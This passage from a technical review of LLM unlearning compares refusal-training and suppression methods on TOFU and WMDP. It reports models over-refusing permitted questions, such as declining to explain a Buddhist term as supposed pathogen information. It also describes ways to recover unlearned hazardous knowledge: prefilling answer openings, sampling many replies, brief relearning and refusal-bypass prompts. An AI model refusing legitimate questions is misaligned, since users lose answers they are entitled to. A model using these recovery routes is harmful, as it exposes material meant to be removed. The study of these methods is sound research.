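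Ju and colleagues report implementing RMU and TRU according to the original protocols and running the other methods with the default settings of OpenUnlearning, a shared software framework. This is reasonable, but default settings may not suit a new model or forget set. Ju and colleagues cite work showing that methods like RMU depend strongly on the choice of layer and on how hard the training pushes the model. When Tan and colleagues used OpenUnlearning to forget 10% of TOFU's authors, utility afterwards was often much higher than in Ju and colleagues' runs.

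| Utility after forgetting 10% of TOFU | Ju and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Tan and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B | Tan and colleagues, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.626 | 0.598 | 0.623 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient difference | 0.000 | 0.436 | 0.617 |
| NPO | 0.030 | 0.418 | 0.540 |
| RMU | 0.000 | 0.448 | 0.030 |

Some of the difference reflects weaker forgetting. NPO's extraction strength was 0.10 and 0.14 in Tan and colleagues' runs, while Ju and colleagues reduced it to 0.03. But gradient difference, which uses neither a projection nor a replacement response, reached 0.03 on Llama 2 7B and lost almost no utility. RMU performed tolerably on one of Tan and colleagues' models and collapsed on the other, so its collapse in Ju and colleagues' TOFU experiments need not be a mistake on their part.

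The near-zero scores therefore show that these methods are fragile and that nobody had tuned them for this task, not that unrestricted updates inevitably ruin a model. NSRU's own scores don't depend on the other methods and remain impressive, but RMU's published figures give a fairer estimate of NSRU's advantage on WMDP. Compared with those figures, NSRU's accuracy is about four points lower on hazardous biology and half a point lower on hazardous cybersecurity, for a similar loss on MMLU. RMU's figures also come from a single model that had unlearned both subjects, while Ju and colleagues report the two separately.

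NSRU may have a larger advantage on closely related knowledge. Li and colleagues found that RMU preserved accuracy in college biology and computer science but greatly reduced it in introductory virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the hazardous material. With NSRU, accuracy fell by an average of one point across biology-related subjects and three points across cybersecurity-related ones. These averages could hide a steep fall in one subject, so separate scores for virology and computer security would better test whether the projection protects the knowledge closest to the forget set.

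## Does learning a replacement remove the old answer?

A model that answers the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father with a polite refusal may still encode the answer "civil engineer" in its weights. Some researchers count unlearning as successful once the model reliably gives the new answer. Others want the old answer removed from the weights, because the model may otherwise give it again.

*Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) similarly divides existing methods into "knowledge deletion", which changes the weights, and "distinguishable refusal", which usually leaves them alone and relies on a prompt or a separate detector to catch questions about the forget set. A detector does not remove the old answer from the model. The paper argues against deletion because knowledge is too entangled inside a model to remove cleanly, which is also a good argument for settling for a reliable refusal. *On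 the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) sets a stricter goal, a model that neither shows nor retains any information about the forget set.

The right goal depends partly on who has access to the model. Someone using a company's chatbot sees only the refusal, but someone with the weights can write the opening words of the reply, sample thousands of replies, or train the model further. Target-guided fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could in principle meet both goals, but only if learning the new answer also removes the old one.

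### Training on the replacement alone

To test this, Ju and colleagues used NSRU to make a model forget 5% of TOFU's authors, then repeated the run without the term that makes the original answer less likely. They kept the replacement responses, the retention loss and the projection the same.

| Model | Extraction strength | Match with replacement | Retain ROUGE | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.957 | 0.074 | 0.980 | 0.626 |
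| NSRU without suppression | 0.830 | 0.872 | 0.980 | 0.627 |
| Full NSRU | 0.000 | 0.482 | 0.963 | 0.686 |

Of the two NSRU models, the one without suppression gives better replies, because it reproduces the chosen refusals far more closely. But its extraction strength of 0.83 means that, on average, it needs only the first sixth of an original answer to complete the rest word for word. In the published example, the refusal begins "The query asks" and the original answer begins "The father of". The model has learned to continue "The" with "query" rather than "father", but a user who supplies "The father" bypasses that choice. Little else seems to have changed, since retain ROUGE and utility are almost the same as before unlearning.

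Suppression fixes the extraction problem but weakens the refusal. When Ju and colleagues raised the suppression weight, the match with the replacement fell from 0.77 to 0.45, probably because gradient ascent also lowers the probability of ordinary words that the refusal shares with the original answer. Their standard weight of 1.0 may be higher than necessary, since extraction strength was zero at every weight they tried, including the lowest, which kept the match at 0.77.

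The full method also remained effective when the old answers were tested in other ways. On gap-filling questions made from the forget-set material, which supply the words around the missing fact, NSRU gave the correct words a probability of about 0.00001, compared with 0.005 for NPO. On WMDP, prompts designed to bypass refusals raised its accuracy to at most 26.6% on biology and 29.5% on cybersecurity. Guessing gives 25% on both.

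Liao and colleagues ran a similar ablation on TRU, which trains the model on a reasoning trace and a refusal and adds a small amount of gradient difference. The table shows the average of their three unlearning grades and the average of their three retention grades, both out of 10.

| Method | WMDP biology: unlearning | WMDP biology: retention | TOFU: unlearning | TOFU: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
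| Full TRU | 7.01 | 4.19 | 7.00 | 4.90 |
| Without gradient difference | 3.04 | 2.99 | 4.31 | 5.32 |

TRU reports that both unlearning and retention quality decrease without the gradient difference loss, but retention on TOFU rose. The unlearning grades did fall, so suppression makes the refusals better in TRU, which is the opposite of NSRU's result.

The choice of test questions may explain the difference. Ju and colleagues measured refusals on the same questions they had used for training. Liao and colleagues used questions the model had not practised refusing, such as WMDP's multiple-choice questions after training on passages from papers. A model needs little help to repeat a memorised refusal on a familiar question, but on a new one, weakening its habit of answering may make a refusal more likely. Too much suppression still does harm, as unlearning grades fell when Liao and colleagues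 raised the suppression weight from 0.3 to 1.0.

However, the researchers removed gradient difference's suppression term and its retention loss together, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of suppression. The grades also can't show whether the old answers survive, especially on TOFU, where the questions are about real authors who were never in the forget set.

### Asking the same question many times

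A chatbot usually picks each token at random according to its probability, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Most unlearning tests instead take the most likely token at every step, so an old answer that has become the second most likely seems to have disappeared.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured what happens when someone keeps asking. Their metric is the expected score of the most revealing reply out of k:

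leak@k = E[max(S₁, S₂, …, S_k)]

On TOFU, each S is 1 if a separate language model judges that the reply implies the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. For each question, 200 replies were sampled from versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The task was to forget 10% of the authors. The last column gives the average score on retained questions.

| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 128 replies | Retained questions |
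|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| Partial model collapse | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.149 | 0.235 |

A model that never saw the authors reaches 0.622, because with 128 attempts it can guess many genres, birthplaces and yes/no answers. NPO reaches 0.745, and only the 0.12 difference is evidence that it leaves something behind. That difference is about half the gap for the model before unlearning.

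The average leak rate over single replies hides much of the effect of random sampling. With NPO, 19% of questions leaked when the model always took the most likely token, and 20.5% of replies leaked under random sampling. These rates are close only because opposite changes cancelled out. Under random sampling, questions that had seemed safe leaked in about 11% of replies, while those that had leaked before did so in only 62%.

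Whether the old answer leaks often depends on one early token. In a test on news articles, Reisizadeh and colleagues examined replies that revealed the price of a driving test. The first digit had a probability of 0.18 and the last had 0.86, because each correct digit made the next more likely. Sampling can therefore produce, by chance, the same opening that an attacker with the weights would type in deliberately.

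This matters for template refusals, although the study didn't include any. In the earlier example, one training step left the model starting its reply with "I" 98% of the time and with "The" 0.5% of the time. Over 128 replies, the chance that at least one begins with "The" is 1 − 0.995¹²⁸, or 47%. If training hasn't made the rest of the old answer less likely, that reply may well continue to "civil engineer".

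Partial model collapse is the method in the study closest to target-guided unlearning. It samples the model's replies to forget-set questions, uses a preference model to choose among them, and trains on the chosen ones. It doesn't explicitly train against the original answer or require it as input, yet it leaks far less than NPO. So training toward something new can displace the old answer, at least from what the model is likely to write. But the score on retained questions also fell by more than a third, so some of the reduction in leakage may reflect general damage to the model.

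Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, RULE (unrelated to the reinforcement method of the same name), samples replies throughout training and adds those that leak to the forget set for further suppression. With gradient difference as the underlying loss, leakage after 128 replies was 0.041, and the score on retained questions was 0.397, slightly higher than before unlearning. Much of the weakness of ordinary suppression may therefore come from suppressing only one wording of each answer.

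### Relearning from a few examples

Training the model further is another way to check whether traces of the old answer remain. A little training on related material may bring the answer back if it was only blocked, whereas a model that has lost it should have to learn it again from scratch.

Liao and colleagues retrained their TRU model on examples from WMDP's biology forget set. The average unlearning grade dropped from 7.01 to 6.56 after one pass through 15 examples, and to 6.62 after three passes through 5 examples. They describe the method as stable under relearning, but this is a very light test. At their reported batch size of 16, it amounts to one weight update in the first case and three in the second. The grade also wouldn't show whether hazardous knowledge had become easier to extract while the model still refused.

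*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) reports a tougher test. They built 150 unlearned models with eight methods and trained each for one pass on the whole forget set, 400 questions about TOFU's fictional authors. They gave the same training to a retrained model, which had never seen those questions, and compared the gains. Their stability score is 1 if the unlearned and retrained models change by the same amount. For word overlap with the correct answers, it was only 0.20. A single unlearned model with that score would have gained about nine times as much as the retrained model.

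Lee and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that survived unlearning. Some of it may instead reflect sentence patterns, because a model that stops refusing and writes an ordinary sentence with the wrong profession also gains word overlap without recovering the fact. But the truth ratio, which compares correct and incorrect answers of similar form, was nearly as unstable, with a score of 0.23, and that is harder to explain by sentence patterns. The results pool all eight methods, so they don't show whether replacements help.

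### Looking inside the model

Lee and colleagues' main contribution is the unlearning depth score, which tests whether an unlearned model's internal state still encodes the old fact. Computing it requires three models: the original, the unlearned one, and one retrained without the forget set. The score uses activation patching, which works as follows for the running example.

1. Split the original answer into the lead-in, "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a", and the fact, "civil engineer".
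2. Run the question and the full answer through the original model and record the log-probability of each token in the fact.
3. Run the same text through the retrained model. At one layer, copy its hidden states, the vectors passed on to the next layer, from the positions where the model predicts "civil" and "engineer".
4. Put these vectors into the original model at the same layer and positions, let the remaining layers finish the calculation, and record how far the average log-probability of the fact drops. Repeat for every layer.
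5. Do the same with hidden states from the unlearned model.

If the unlearned model's states still carry the fact, the original model can read it from them and the drop is small. If the fact is gone, they should hurt the prediction as much as the retrained model's states do. Let R be the drop at a given layer with the retrained model's states and U the drop with the unlearned model's. The score for one question is

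Σ min(max(U, 0), R) / Σ R

where both sums cover the layers at which R exceeds 0.05. A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the retrained model. The threshold mostly excludes early layers, where swapping the states makes little difference. The original model's later layers can still look back at the unchanged positions for "Hsiao Yun-Hwa" and retrieve the fact again.

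Lee and colleagues give figures for a model trained with DPO to prefer refusals, on a question whose answer is "historical fiction":

| Layer | Drop with retrained model's states | Drop with unlearned model's states | Share erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.23 |
| 15 (last) | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.25 |

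These five layers give a score of 0.862/4.249, or 0.20, close to the published score of 0.209 over all qualifying layers. At the last layer, the retrained model's states make each token of "historical fiction" about 5.5 times less likely, while the unlearned model's states make it only 1.5 times less likely.

A simpler technique, the logit lens, uses the original model's output layer to convert each layer's states directly into token probabilities. By this measure, the same fact was 80% erased. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning can change the states into a form that the output layer can't read but the original model's remaining layers can still correct. Patching can therefore detect knowledge that remains in this altered form.

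To check the depth score, they compared 30 models trained on data that included the forget set with 30 trained without it. Given a random pair with one model from each group, the score ranked the two correctly 97% of the time, compared with 89% for extraction strength. A threshold of 0.77 separated the groups best, and they suggest using it to decide whether the forget set has been erased from a model. A model that had never seen half of the forget set scored 0.496, close to the ideal of 0.5.

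However, all the unlearned models were versions of one 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned TOFU through brief fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues also tried the score on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but only to confirm that it tracks how much of the forget set a model has seen. They did not test unlearning methods at those sizes, or facts from a model's original training. The score also covers only short factual phrases, not the long explanations that matter for hazardous knowledge.

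### Which replacements reach the fact

The table gives the depth score for each method's best configuration, which Lee and colleagues chose using a combined measure of forgetting, privacy and utility that didn't include depth. The privacy column shows how closely the model matches a retrained one when someone tries to infer from its output whether it was trained on the forget set. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

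| Method | Training signal on forget-set questions | Depth | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Model's own predictions with the correct token pushed down | 0.871 | 0.091 |
| AltPO | Plausible alternative preferred to original | 0.816 | 0.952 |
| SimNPO | Original pushed down | 0.739 | 0.816 |
| DPO with refusals | "I don't know" preferred to original | 0.686 | 0.757 |
| RMU | Internal states pushed in a random direction | 0.667 | 0.711 |
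| NPO | Original pushed down | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| Gradient difference | Original pushed down | 0.515 | 0.789 |
| Plain refusal training | "I don't know" | 0.251 | 0.000 |

The most useful comparison is between the two methods that teach "I don't know": DPO and plain refusal training. They use the same kind of replacement and the same retention loss, but DPO also pushes down the original answer. DPO's depth score is 0.686, while plain refusal training's is 0.251. Poor tuning doesn't explain the lower score, because Lee and colleagues tried 18 configurations of plain refusal training and none scored above 0.253. The comparison agrees with NSRU's ablation, which used a different model and measure.

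Plain refusal training did much better on yes/no questions than on any other type. In a model with an overall score of 0.076, yes/no questions averaged 0.624, while people's names averaged 0.025 and every other type was below 0.05. Only 21 of the 361 questions were yes/no, but they account for almost half of the overall score. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" negates "yes" or "no" and so changes deeper layers, whereas it is unrelated in meaning to a name or a book title.

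A simpler explanation is where the fact appears in the answer. In a yes/no answer, the fact is the first word, so training the model to begin with "I" directly lowers the probability of "Yes" at the scored position. In other answers, the fact comes after words such as "The author's full name is". A model trained to refuse isn't trained to predict anything after those words, so its predictions there hardly change. Testing answers that open with a name could separate the two explanations, because only the position explanation predicts a high score for them.

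Position also helps explain AltPO's result, because its alternative answers can share the original's wording up to the point where the fact appears. But much of its lead over NPO comes from tuning. The learning rate chosen for AltPO was 2.5 times NPO's. When Lee and colleagues included depth in the selection criteria, they picked the higher rate for NPO too, and its score rose by 0.199 to about 0.82. AltPO's rose by only 0.016, to about 0.83. Specifying an alternative answer therefore adds little depth by itself, though it may make strong training less damaging.

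UNDIAL has the highest score. It takes the original model's prediction at each step, subtracts 10 from the correct token's logit, and trains the model toward the resulting distribution, in which that token is about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others. This acts on the fact itself, but the privacy score of 0.091 shows that the model's output differs greatly from a retrained model's. UNDIAL may have made the old answers suspiciously unlikely. The depth score doesn't measure this because it excludes any damage beyond the retrained model's level.

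So learning a replacement changes the model's internals when the training also pushes against the original answer at the point where the fact appears. Training an alternative answer with AltPO does this well, and training a refusal with DPO does it partly. Training a refusal by itself mainly changes how the reply begins. NSRU and TRU both combine a refusal with gradient ascent on the whole original answer, so they should change the internals more deeply than plain refusals do, but Lee and colleagues tested neither. NSRU's extraction strength of zero doesn't show how deep its changes go, because that metric describes only the output, and gradient difference, which pushes against the old answer in the same way, reached a depth of only 0.515.

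## Do specified refusals spread to other questions?

A model that has learned to refuse questions about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father may also refuse questions about every other author's father. Training toward a replacement response should still cause less collateral damage than gradient ascent, because it slows down once the model has learned the response, while gradient ascent keeps changing the model. In a TRU ablation that supports this expectation, Liao and colleagues removed the reasoning traces and refusals and kept only gradient difference. The average retention grade fell from 4.19 out of 10 to zero on WMDP biology, and from 4.90 to zero on TOFU.

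Specified refusals may spread because a refusal fits almost any question. "I'm not informed on that subject" is a fluent reply to a question about any author, so the refusal examples alone do little to limit refusals to the targeted authors.

Developers want refusals to spread to rewordings of the forget-set questions. *Replay What Matters* (2026) trains refusals on direct questions and fill-in-the-blank prompts, then uses reinforcement learning to extend them to paraphrases and indirect references. Researchers disagree about whether training can keep refusals from spreading beyond the questions they are meant to cover.

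### Why the model refuses when it still knows the answer

Yuan and colleagues explain over-refusal by how training changes answer probabilities. Suppression lowers the probability of the original answers and, because retained questions are so similar to forget-set questions, tends to lower the probability of their correct answers too. An ordinary retention loss directly counteracts this. Refusal training hardly affects the probability of correct answers, but it raises the probability of "I don't know" on forget-set questions, and the increase carries over to retained ones. The ordinary retention loss does little to stop this because it contains no term for refusals.

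In their test on real people, "I don't know" training with a retention loss cut the word overlap between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies about neighbouring people and the correct answers from 0.78 to 0.0015. Yet the average probability the model gave the tokens of those correct answers rose slightly, from 0.338 to 0.355.

These numbers are compatible because the average probability is computed by giving the model the correct preceding tokens before each prediction. Suppose a ten-token answer about another author starts with "The", and every token has a probability of 0.95. Refusal training then raises "I" to 0.60 as the first token and cuts "The" to 0.38, but leaves the other nine predictions unchanged. The average token probability falls only from 0.95 to 0.89, and the retention loss rises from 0.05 to 0.14. But a model that always picks the most likely token now starts every reply with "I",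 so it never reaches the nine tokens it would still predict correctly after "The".

The example also suggests that the missing refusal term is only part of the problem. The retention loss rises when "The" becomes less likely, but it averages that change with nine tokens the model still predicts well. Yuan and colleagues also tried a retention loss that compares the model's whole next-token distribution with the original model's, which penalises a rise in "I". Combined with DPO, it failed just as badly on questions about neighbouring people.

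### The answer preservation loss

Their remedy is a retention loss that compares the two replies directly. For a retained question x with correct answer y and a randomly chosen refusal y_idk, the answer preservation loss is

(1/β) log(1 + (p(y_idk | x) / p(y | x))^β)

The loss falls when the refusal becomes less likely or the correct answer becomes more likely. Its gradient therefore pushes the refusal down and the answer up, and multiplies both pushes by the same weight:

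W = 1 / (1 + (p(y | x) / p(y_idk | x))^β)

Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.1. Suppose the whole correct answer has a probability of e^−2, or about 0.14, and keeps it throughout:

| Probability of the refusal | Correct answer's advantage | Weight W |
|---|---|---|
| e^−32 | e^30 times likelier | 0.05 |
| e^−12 | e^10 times likelier | 0.27 |
| e^−2 | equally likely | 0.50 |

A likelihood-based retention loss would be the same in all three rows, because the correct answer's probability hasn't changed. The answer preservation loss pushes ten times harder in the last row than in the first. Its weight shrinks again as the refusal becomes unlikely, so the downward push fades instead of continuing as it does in gradient ascent.

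On TOFU, plain "I don't know" training and both versions of DPO kept utility at 0.67 or higher when the forget set was 1% of the authors, but utility fell to zero for all three at 5%. Adding answer preservation to "I don't know" training kept utility at about 0.75 for every size of forget set. It limited the spread of refusals but did not remove the old answers, which still had an average token probability of 0.71 at 5%.

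### What MMLU misses

The table gives the refusal methods' scores from the test on real people, including two general benchmarks.

| Model | Neighbour utility | Forget efficacy | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| DPO, likelihood retention | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| DPO, distribution-matching retention | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| "I don't know", likelihood retention | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
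| "I don't know", answer preservation | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

Answer preservation recovered most of the lost utility without weakening forgetting, and its score on neighbours was slightly above the 0.49 for maximum-entropy unlearning. The zeros are partly due to the harmonic mean, but those models' word-overlap scores were also below 0.01, so they were refusing almost every question about people they should have discussed.

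MMLU scores don't distinguish the model that refuses all its neighbour questions from the one that answers most of them. A model can do well on this multiple-choice exam by rating the right option highest, even if it would write "I don't know" when asked to answer in its own words. The exam's academic questions are also unlike one about a film director's nationality. TriviaQA asks short factual questions that require written answers, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that its scores fall more because these questions resemble the forget set.

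Even TriviaQA can fail to reveal the problem. When the researchers repeated the "I don't know" training with a low-rank adapter, utility on neighbouring people was still zero, but the model scored 0.46 on TriviaQA and averaged 0.557 over five general benchmarks, compared with an average of 0.566 before unlearning.

### How much retention data it takes

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested refusals that mention the protected person's name. They report accuracy on questions about retained people as a percentage of its level before unlearning. With plain "I don't know" templates, it fell to 3% without a retention loss and to 52–61% with one. Refusals that named the person, combined with the name-swapped training questions, raised it to 68–76%.

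Naming the person did not by itself keep refusals from spreading to questions about other people. Without a retention loss, accuracy on retained people fell to 0.06% of its former level. The name can limit refusals to that person only if training also includes other names that the model should answer questions about.

The number of retention examples matters too. Liu and colleagues used as many in each pass as there were examples in the forget set. When the forget set contained 5% of the people, the named refusals preserved 68% of the accuracy on everyone else, but at 1% they preserved only 28%. A smaller deletion request can therefore do more harm if the retention data shrinks with it. On TOFU, by contrast, larger forget sets did more damage, so the size of the request alone doesn't predict how far refusals will spread.

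Repeated unlearning requests can also harm performance on other questions. Yuan and colleagues made nine requests in a row, each to unlearn another 10% of TOFU's invented authors. With answer preservation, utility held up at first, then fell over the last few requests to nearly zero. The model still answered questions about the remaining invented authors. The decline came from questions about real authors and world facts, which were never in the retention data.

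Yuan and colleagues suspect that as the retain set shrank, the model could easily keep the few remaining correct answers far more likely than a refusal. The weight W would then stay small, and the retention loss would barely influence training. To test a remedy, they added random examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-response dataset, to keep the retain set at 2,000 examples or more. This largely prevented the decline, even though the new examples were unrelated to the authors in the original data.

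Refusal training worked better on ten smaller requests, each to forget 1% of the authors. Answer preservation kept utility high throughout, and plain "I don't know" training was the only older method whose utility never fell to nearly zero. That fits the argument for a stable endpoint, although "I don't know" training failed on a single request to forget 5%.

### Giving the model a reason to refuse

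Liao and colleagues trained a version on the refusals alone to check whether TRU's reasoning traces limit the spread. The grades are averages out of 10.

| Version | WMDP biology: unlearning | WMDP biology: retention | TOFU: unlearning | TOFU: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning traces | 7.01 | 4.19 | 7.00 | 4.90 |
| Refusals only | 8.99 | 2.87 | 8.97 | 2.41 |

Without the traces, the model refused more questions of every kind. The specificity grade, which is part of the retention average, fell from 2.56 to 0.15 on WMDP biology and from 3.68 to 0.32 on TOFU. Readability rose slightly on WMDP biology because the model's refusals were well written even when they were misplaced.

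One question asked what the term *honji* means in Tendai Buddhism. The refusals-only model declined to answer because the text supposedly contained "sensitive biological information about pathogens". The version with traces discussed the term but garbled the doctrine it comes from.

The unlearning grades for TOFU come from questions about real authors. A higher grade therefore means better unlearning only if the protected category is author profiles in general. If the category includes only the invented authors in the forget set, a higher grade means more over-refusal.

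Traces reduce the spread of refusals but don't stop it. Before unlearning, the specificity grade on TOFU was 8.61. With the full method, it was 4.23 after forgetting 1% of the authors, 3.68 after 5% and 1.17 after 10%, while the grade for refusing rose from 5.65 to 8.01.

Liao and colleagues also tested an overly broad category. They kept the same 1% forget set but changed the description used to generate the targets from "author profile" to "personal information". Specificity dropped from 4.23 to 2.31. The model now refused to say when the first iPhone came out, on the grounds that this might be personal information about a product's introduction. It also refused to give Sherlock Holmes's address or the year the *Titanic* sank.

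With the narrower description, the model answered the iPhone question correctly. On the Sherlock Holmes question, it recalled 221B Baker Street but then claimed that none of the options matched, although that address was option B. The category stated in the prompt influences which questions the model refuses. Its wording is therefore a useful control, but a careless phrase can spread refusals to subjects outside the forget set.

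### Measuring the spread by closeness

The studies so far mostly compare results on neighbouring people with results on general benchmarks, and leave out the questions in between. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built SUITE, a test to measure this range. They chose four topics to forget: the *Challenger* disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. The test covers 25 facts per topic, using direct questions, reversed questions and indirect clues.

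The retained questions fall into 16 tiers, from most to least closely related to the forget set. For the *Challenger* disaster, the closest tier contains questions about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers cover the shuttle *Columbia*, then other accidents and space missions. Separate questions share only the form of a forget-set question, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres, or only a word, such as how deep Challenger Deep is.

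The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained to forget the four topics one after another. All figures are percentages. A fact targeted for forgetting counts as retained if the model's answer to any version of its question reveals it. JensUn and JensUn++ train the model toward a refusal, while the other three methods suppress the answer. PDU does so by treating unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem.

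| Method | Facts still known | Closest tier | Tiers 1–10 | Tiers 11–15 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| Gradient difference | 38 | 17.3 | 37.2 | 47.0 | 57.2 |
| NPO | 29 | 24.0 | 30.9 | 45.4 | 58.2 |
| PDU | 33 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 56.4 | 58.5 |
| JensUn | 14 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 53.0 | 58.9 |
| JensUn++ | 3 | 38.7 | 40.1 | 54.6 | 57.8 |

Every method lowered scores most, relative to the starting score, on the questions closest to the facts being unlearned, while MMLU scores changed by less than a point. Training toward a refusal did not lower scores on other questions more than suppression did. JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues designed, caused the most forgetting and the smallest loss on the closest tier. PDU preserved slightly more on the other tiers, but it left a third of the facts recoverable.

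JensUn++ addresses the weakness in the ten-token example. Its retention loss compares the updated model's predictions with the original model's and gives the first token half the total weight, because an error there changes the rest of the reply. In the example, the first token would count for half of the loss instead of a tenth.

The method also trains the model to switch to a refusal partway through the original answer, which should help against users who supply the opening words. For the *Challenger* topic, removing this training left 48% of the facts recoverable, compared with none for the full method, and barely changed the average score on retained questions. So a model can learn to refuse in more situations without also refusing questions on other subjects.

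The choice of retention data had a larger effect on the closest questions. Peleg and colleagues trained JensUn++ on direct questions about the disaster, with retention questions from tiers 1 to 5 only. The model then answered none of the 25 closest questions correctly, down from 11 before unlearning, although its MMLU score rose from 58.0 to 58.5. None of the retention questions were about other aspects of the shuttle, so training did not penalise the model for refusing every question that mentioned *Challenger*. With SUITE's full training data, which includes other questions from the closest tier, the model answered 9 of the 25 correctly.

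Training on questions that match the forget set only in form also helps. Leaving them out lowered the score on tiers 1 to 10 from 34.4% to 30.8%. Peleg and colleagues also pair each retention example with a forget-set example of the same type, so that the model has to tell them apart by subject. Without the pairing, the score was 30.4%. These ablations cover a single topic, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

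Training on one topic can also change refusals on topics that seem less related, and it can reduce them as well as increase them. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, used NPO to make models stop refusing harmful requests on one topic. In a Mistral model, unlearning refusals on a safety topic also cut the refusal rate for cybersecurity requests from 67% to 10%, while MMLU fell by about one point. Adding retention examples from the affected topics restored the refusal rate for cybersecurity and partly restored the rates for others.

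### When the user supplies the answer

A user might paste in a biography that describes Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father as a civil engineer, then ask what the father does. The model can answer from the biography alone, and the user already has the information. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, tested whether unlearned models can still answer such questions. They used six methods to make two models forget 5% of TOFU's authors, then asked the forget-set questions with the correct answers included in the prompt.

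All six methods reduced performance on the smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, by 15.5% to 100%. When asked how an author brings Kuwait into books written in French, the DPO model replied only "patrie", French for "homeland", even though the prompt contained the full answer. DPO was the only method that trained toward refusals, so the study shows that unlearning in general can interfere with reading but provides little evidence about refusals in particular.

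UNDIAL, which trains toward an adjusted version of the model's own predictions, preserved this ability best across the two models. Peng and colleagues attribute this to its defined target, which would support the case for a stable endpoint. But UNDIAL also produced less forgetting than NPO or RMU, which may explain some of its advantage.

Their remedy adds another retention term. For each forget-set question q with its answer supplied as context c, it penalises the difference between the new model's predictions and the original's:

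KL(p_new(· | q, c) ‖ p_original(· | q, c))

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. The researchers added the term to NPO, RMU and UNDIAL. After that, a language model scored answers with context on a scale from 0 to 1, and the scores were at least 0.95 in every case. RMU improved the most, from 0.00 to 0.99 on Gemma-2B-IT. NPO did slightly worse on the same questions without context, where lower is better, as its score rose from 0.19 to 0.25.

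Whether a developer should add this term depends on the reason for unlearning. Peng and colleagues have in mind material that is harmless for the user to have, such as personal records or a book chapter. If the material is instructions for making a pathogen more infectious, a developer may well want the model to keep refusing even when the user has pasted them in.

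## Does it matter which weights or directions change?

Retention losses and carefully chosen training questions limit the spread of refusals by changing what the model learns from. Researchers also try to limit this spread by restricting which parts of the model can change. They call such updates "local", which can mean that an update changes few weights, changes the weights that store the fact, or changes the model's responses only to certain inputs. Developers ultimately want the last of these, but many methods restrict the weights in the hope that this will also limit which responses change.

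### Why restricting the weights is not enough

The output of a feed-forward layer, the part of the model that AlphaEdit treats as a store of facts, is a weighted sum:

output(x) = m₁(x)v₁ + m₂(x)v₂ + m₃(x)v₃ + …

Each v is a value vector of trained weights, and its coefficient m(x) determines how much it contributes to the output for input x. If training changes v₁ by Δv₁, the output shifts by m₁(x)Δv₁ for every input x, including those in the retain set.

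Suppose the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father has coefficients of 2 and 1 on two value vectors, and a question about another author's father has 2 and 0.5. The vector v₁ stores the profession "civil engineer", and unlearning must shift the output for Hsiao's question by b. Several updates would do this:

| Change to v₁ | Change to v₂ | Shift for Hsiao's question | Shift for the other question |
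|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5b | none | b | b |
| none | b | b | 0.5b |
| −0.5b | 2b | b | 0 |

Changing only the vector that stores the fact disturbs the other author's answer the most. The only update in the table that leaves that answer unchanged changes both vectors, and by larger amounts. So an update can change only the few weights that store the fact and still affect other answers. Its effect on each input depends on how the changes combine.

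### Random regions against chosen ones

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether unlearning works better in the weights that store the forget set. They began with three existing methods for finding those weights, and used each one to rank the value vectors:

- *Activations* favours vectors that contribute most when the model processes the forgotten answer.
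- *MemFlex* looks for vectors with a large gradient on forget-set questions that points in a different direction from the gradient on retained ones.
- *WAGLE* estimates how much each weight would contribute to forgetting and subtracts a penalty for interfering with retention.

The task was to forget 10% of TOFU's authors. For each method, the researchers applied NPO to the top 10% of value vectors and kept all other weights fixed. They compared the results with those from applying NPO to a random 10% of value vectors.

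A method can look good because unlearning stopped at a convenient point, so each unlearned model's weights were blended with the original's in steps of 5%, and every blend was measured. One score is the area under the curve of retention against forgetting, both based on extraction strength. A perfect method would score 1, and a method that lost the answers it should keep as fast as those it should forget would score about 0.5. The other score is forget quality at the point where utility has fallen to 95% of its original value, on a logarithmic scale where values closer to zero are better.

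| Region | Llama 3.1 8B: area | Llama 3.1 8B: forget quality | OLMo 2 7B: area | OLMo 2 7B: forget quality |
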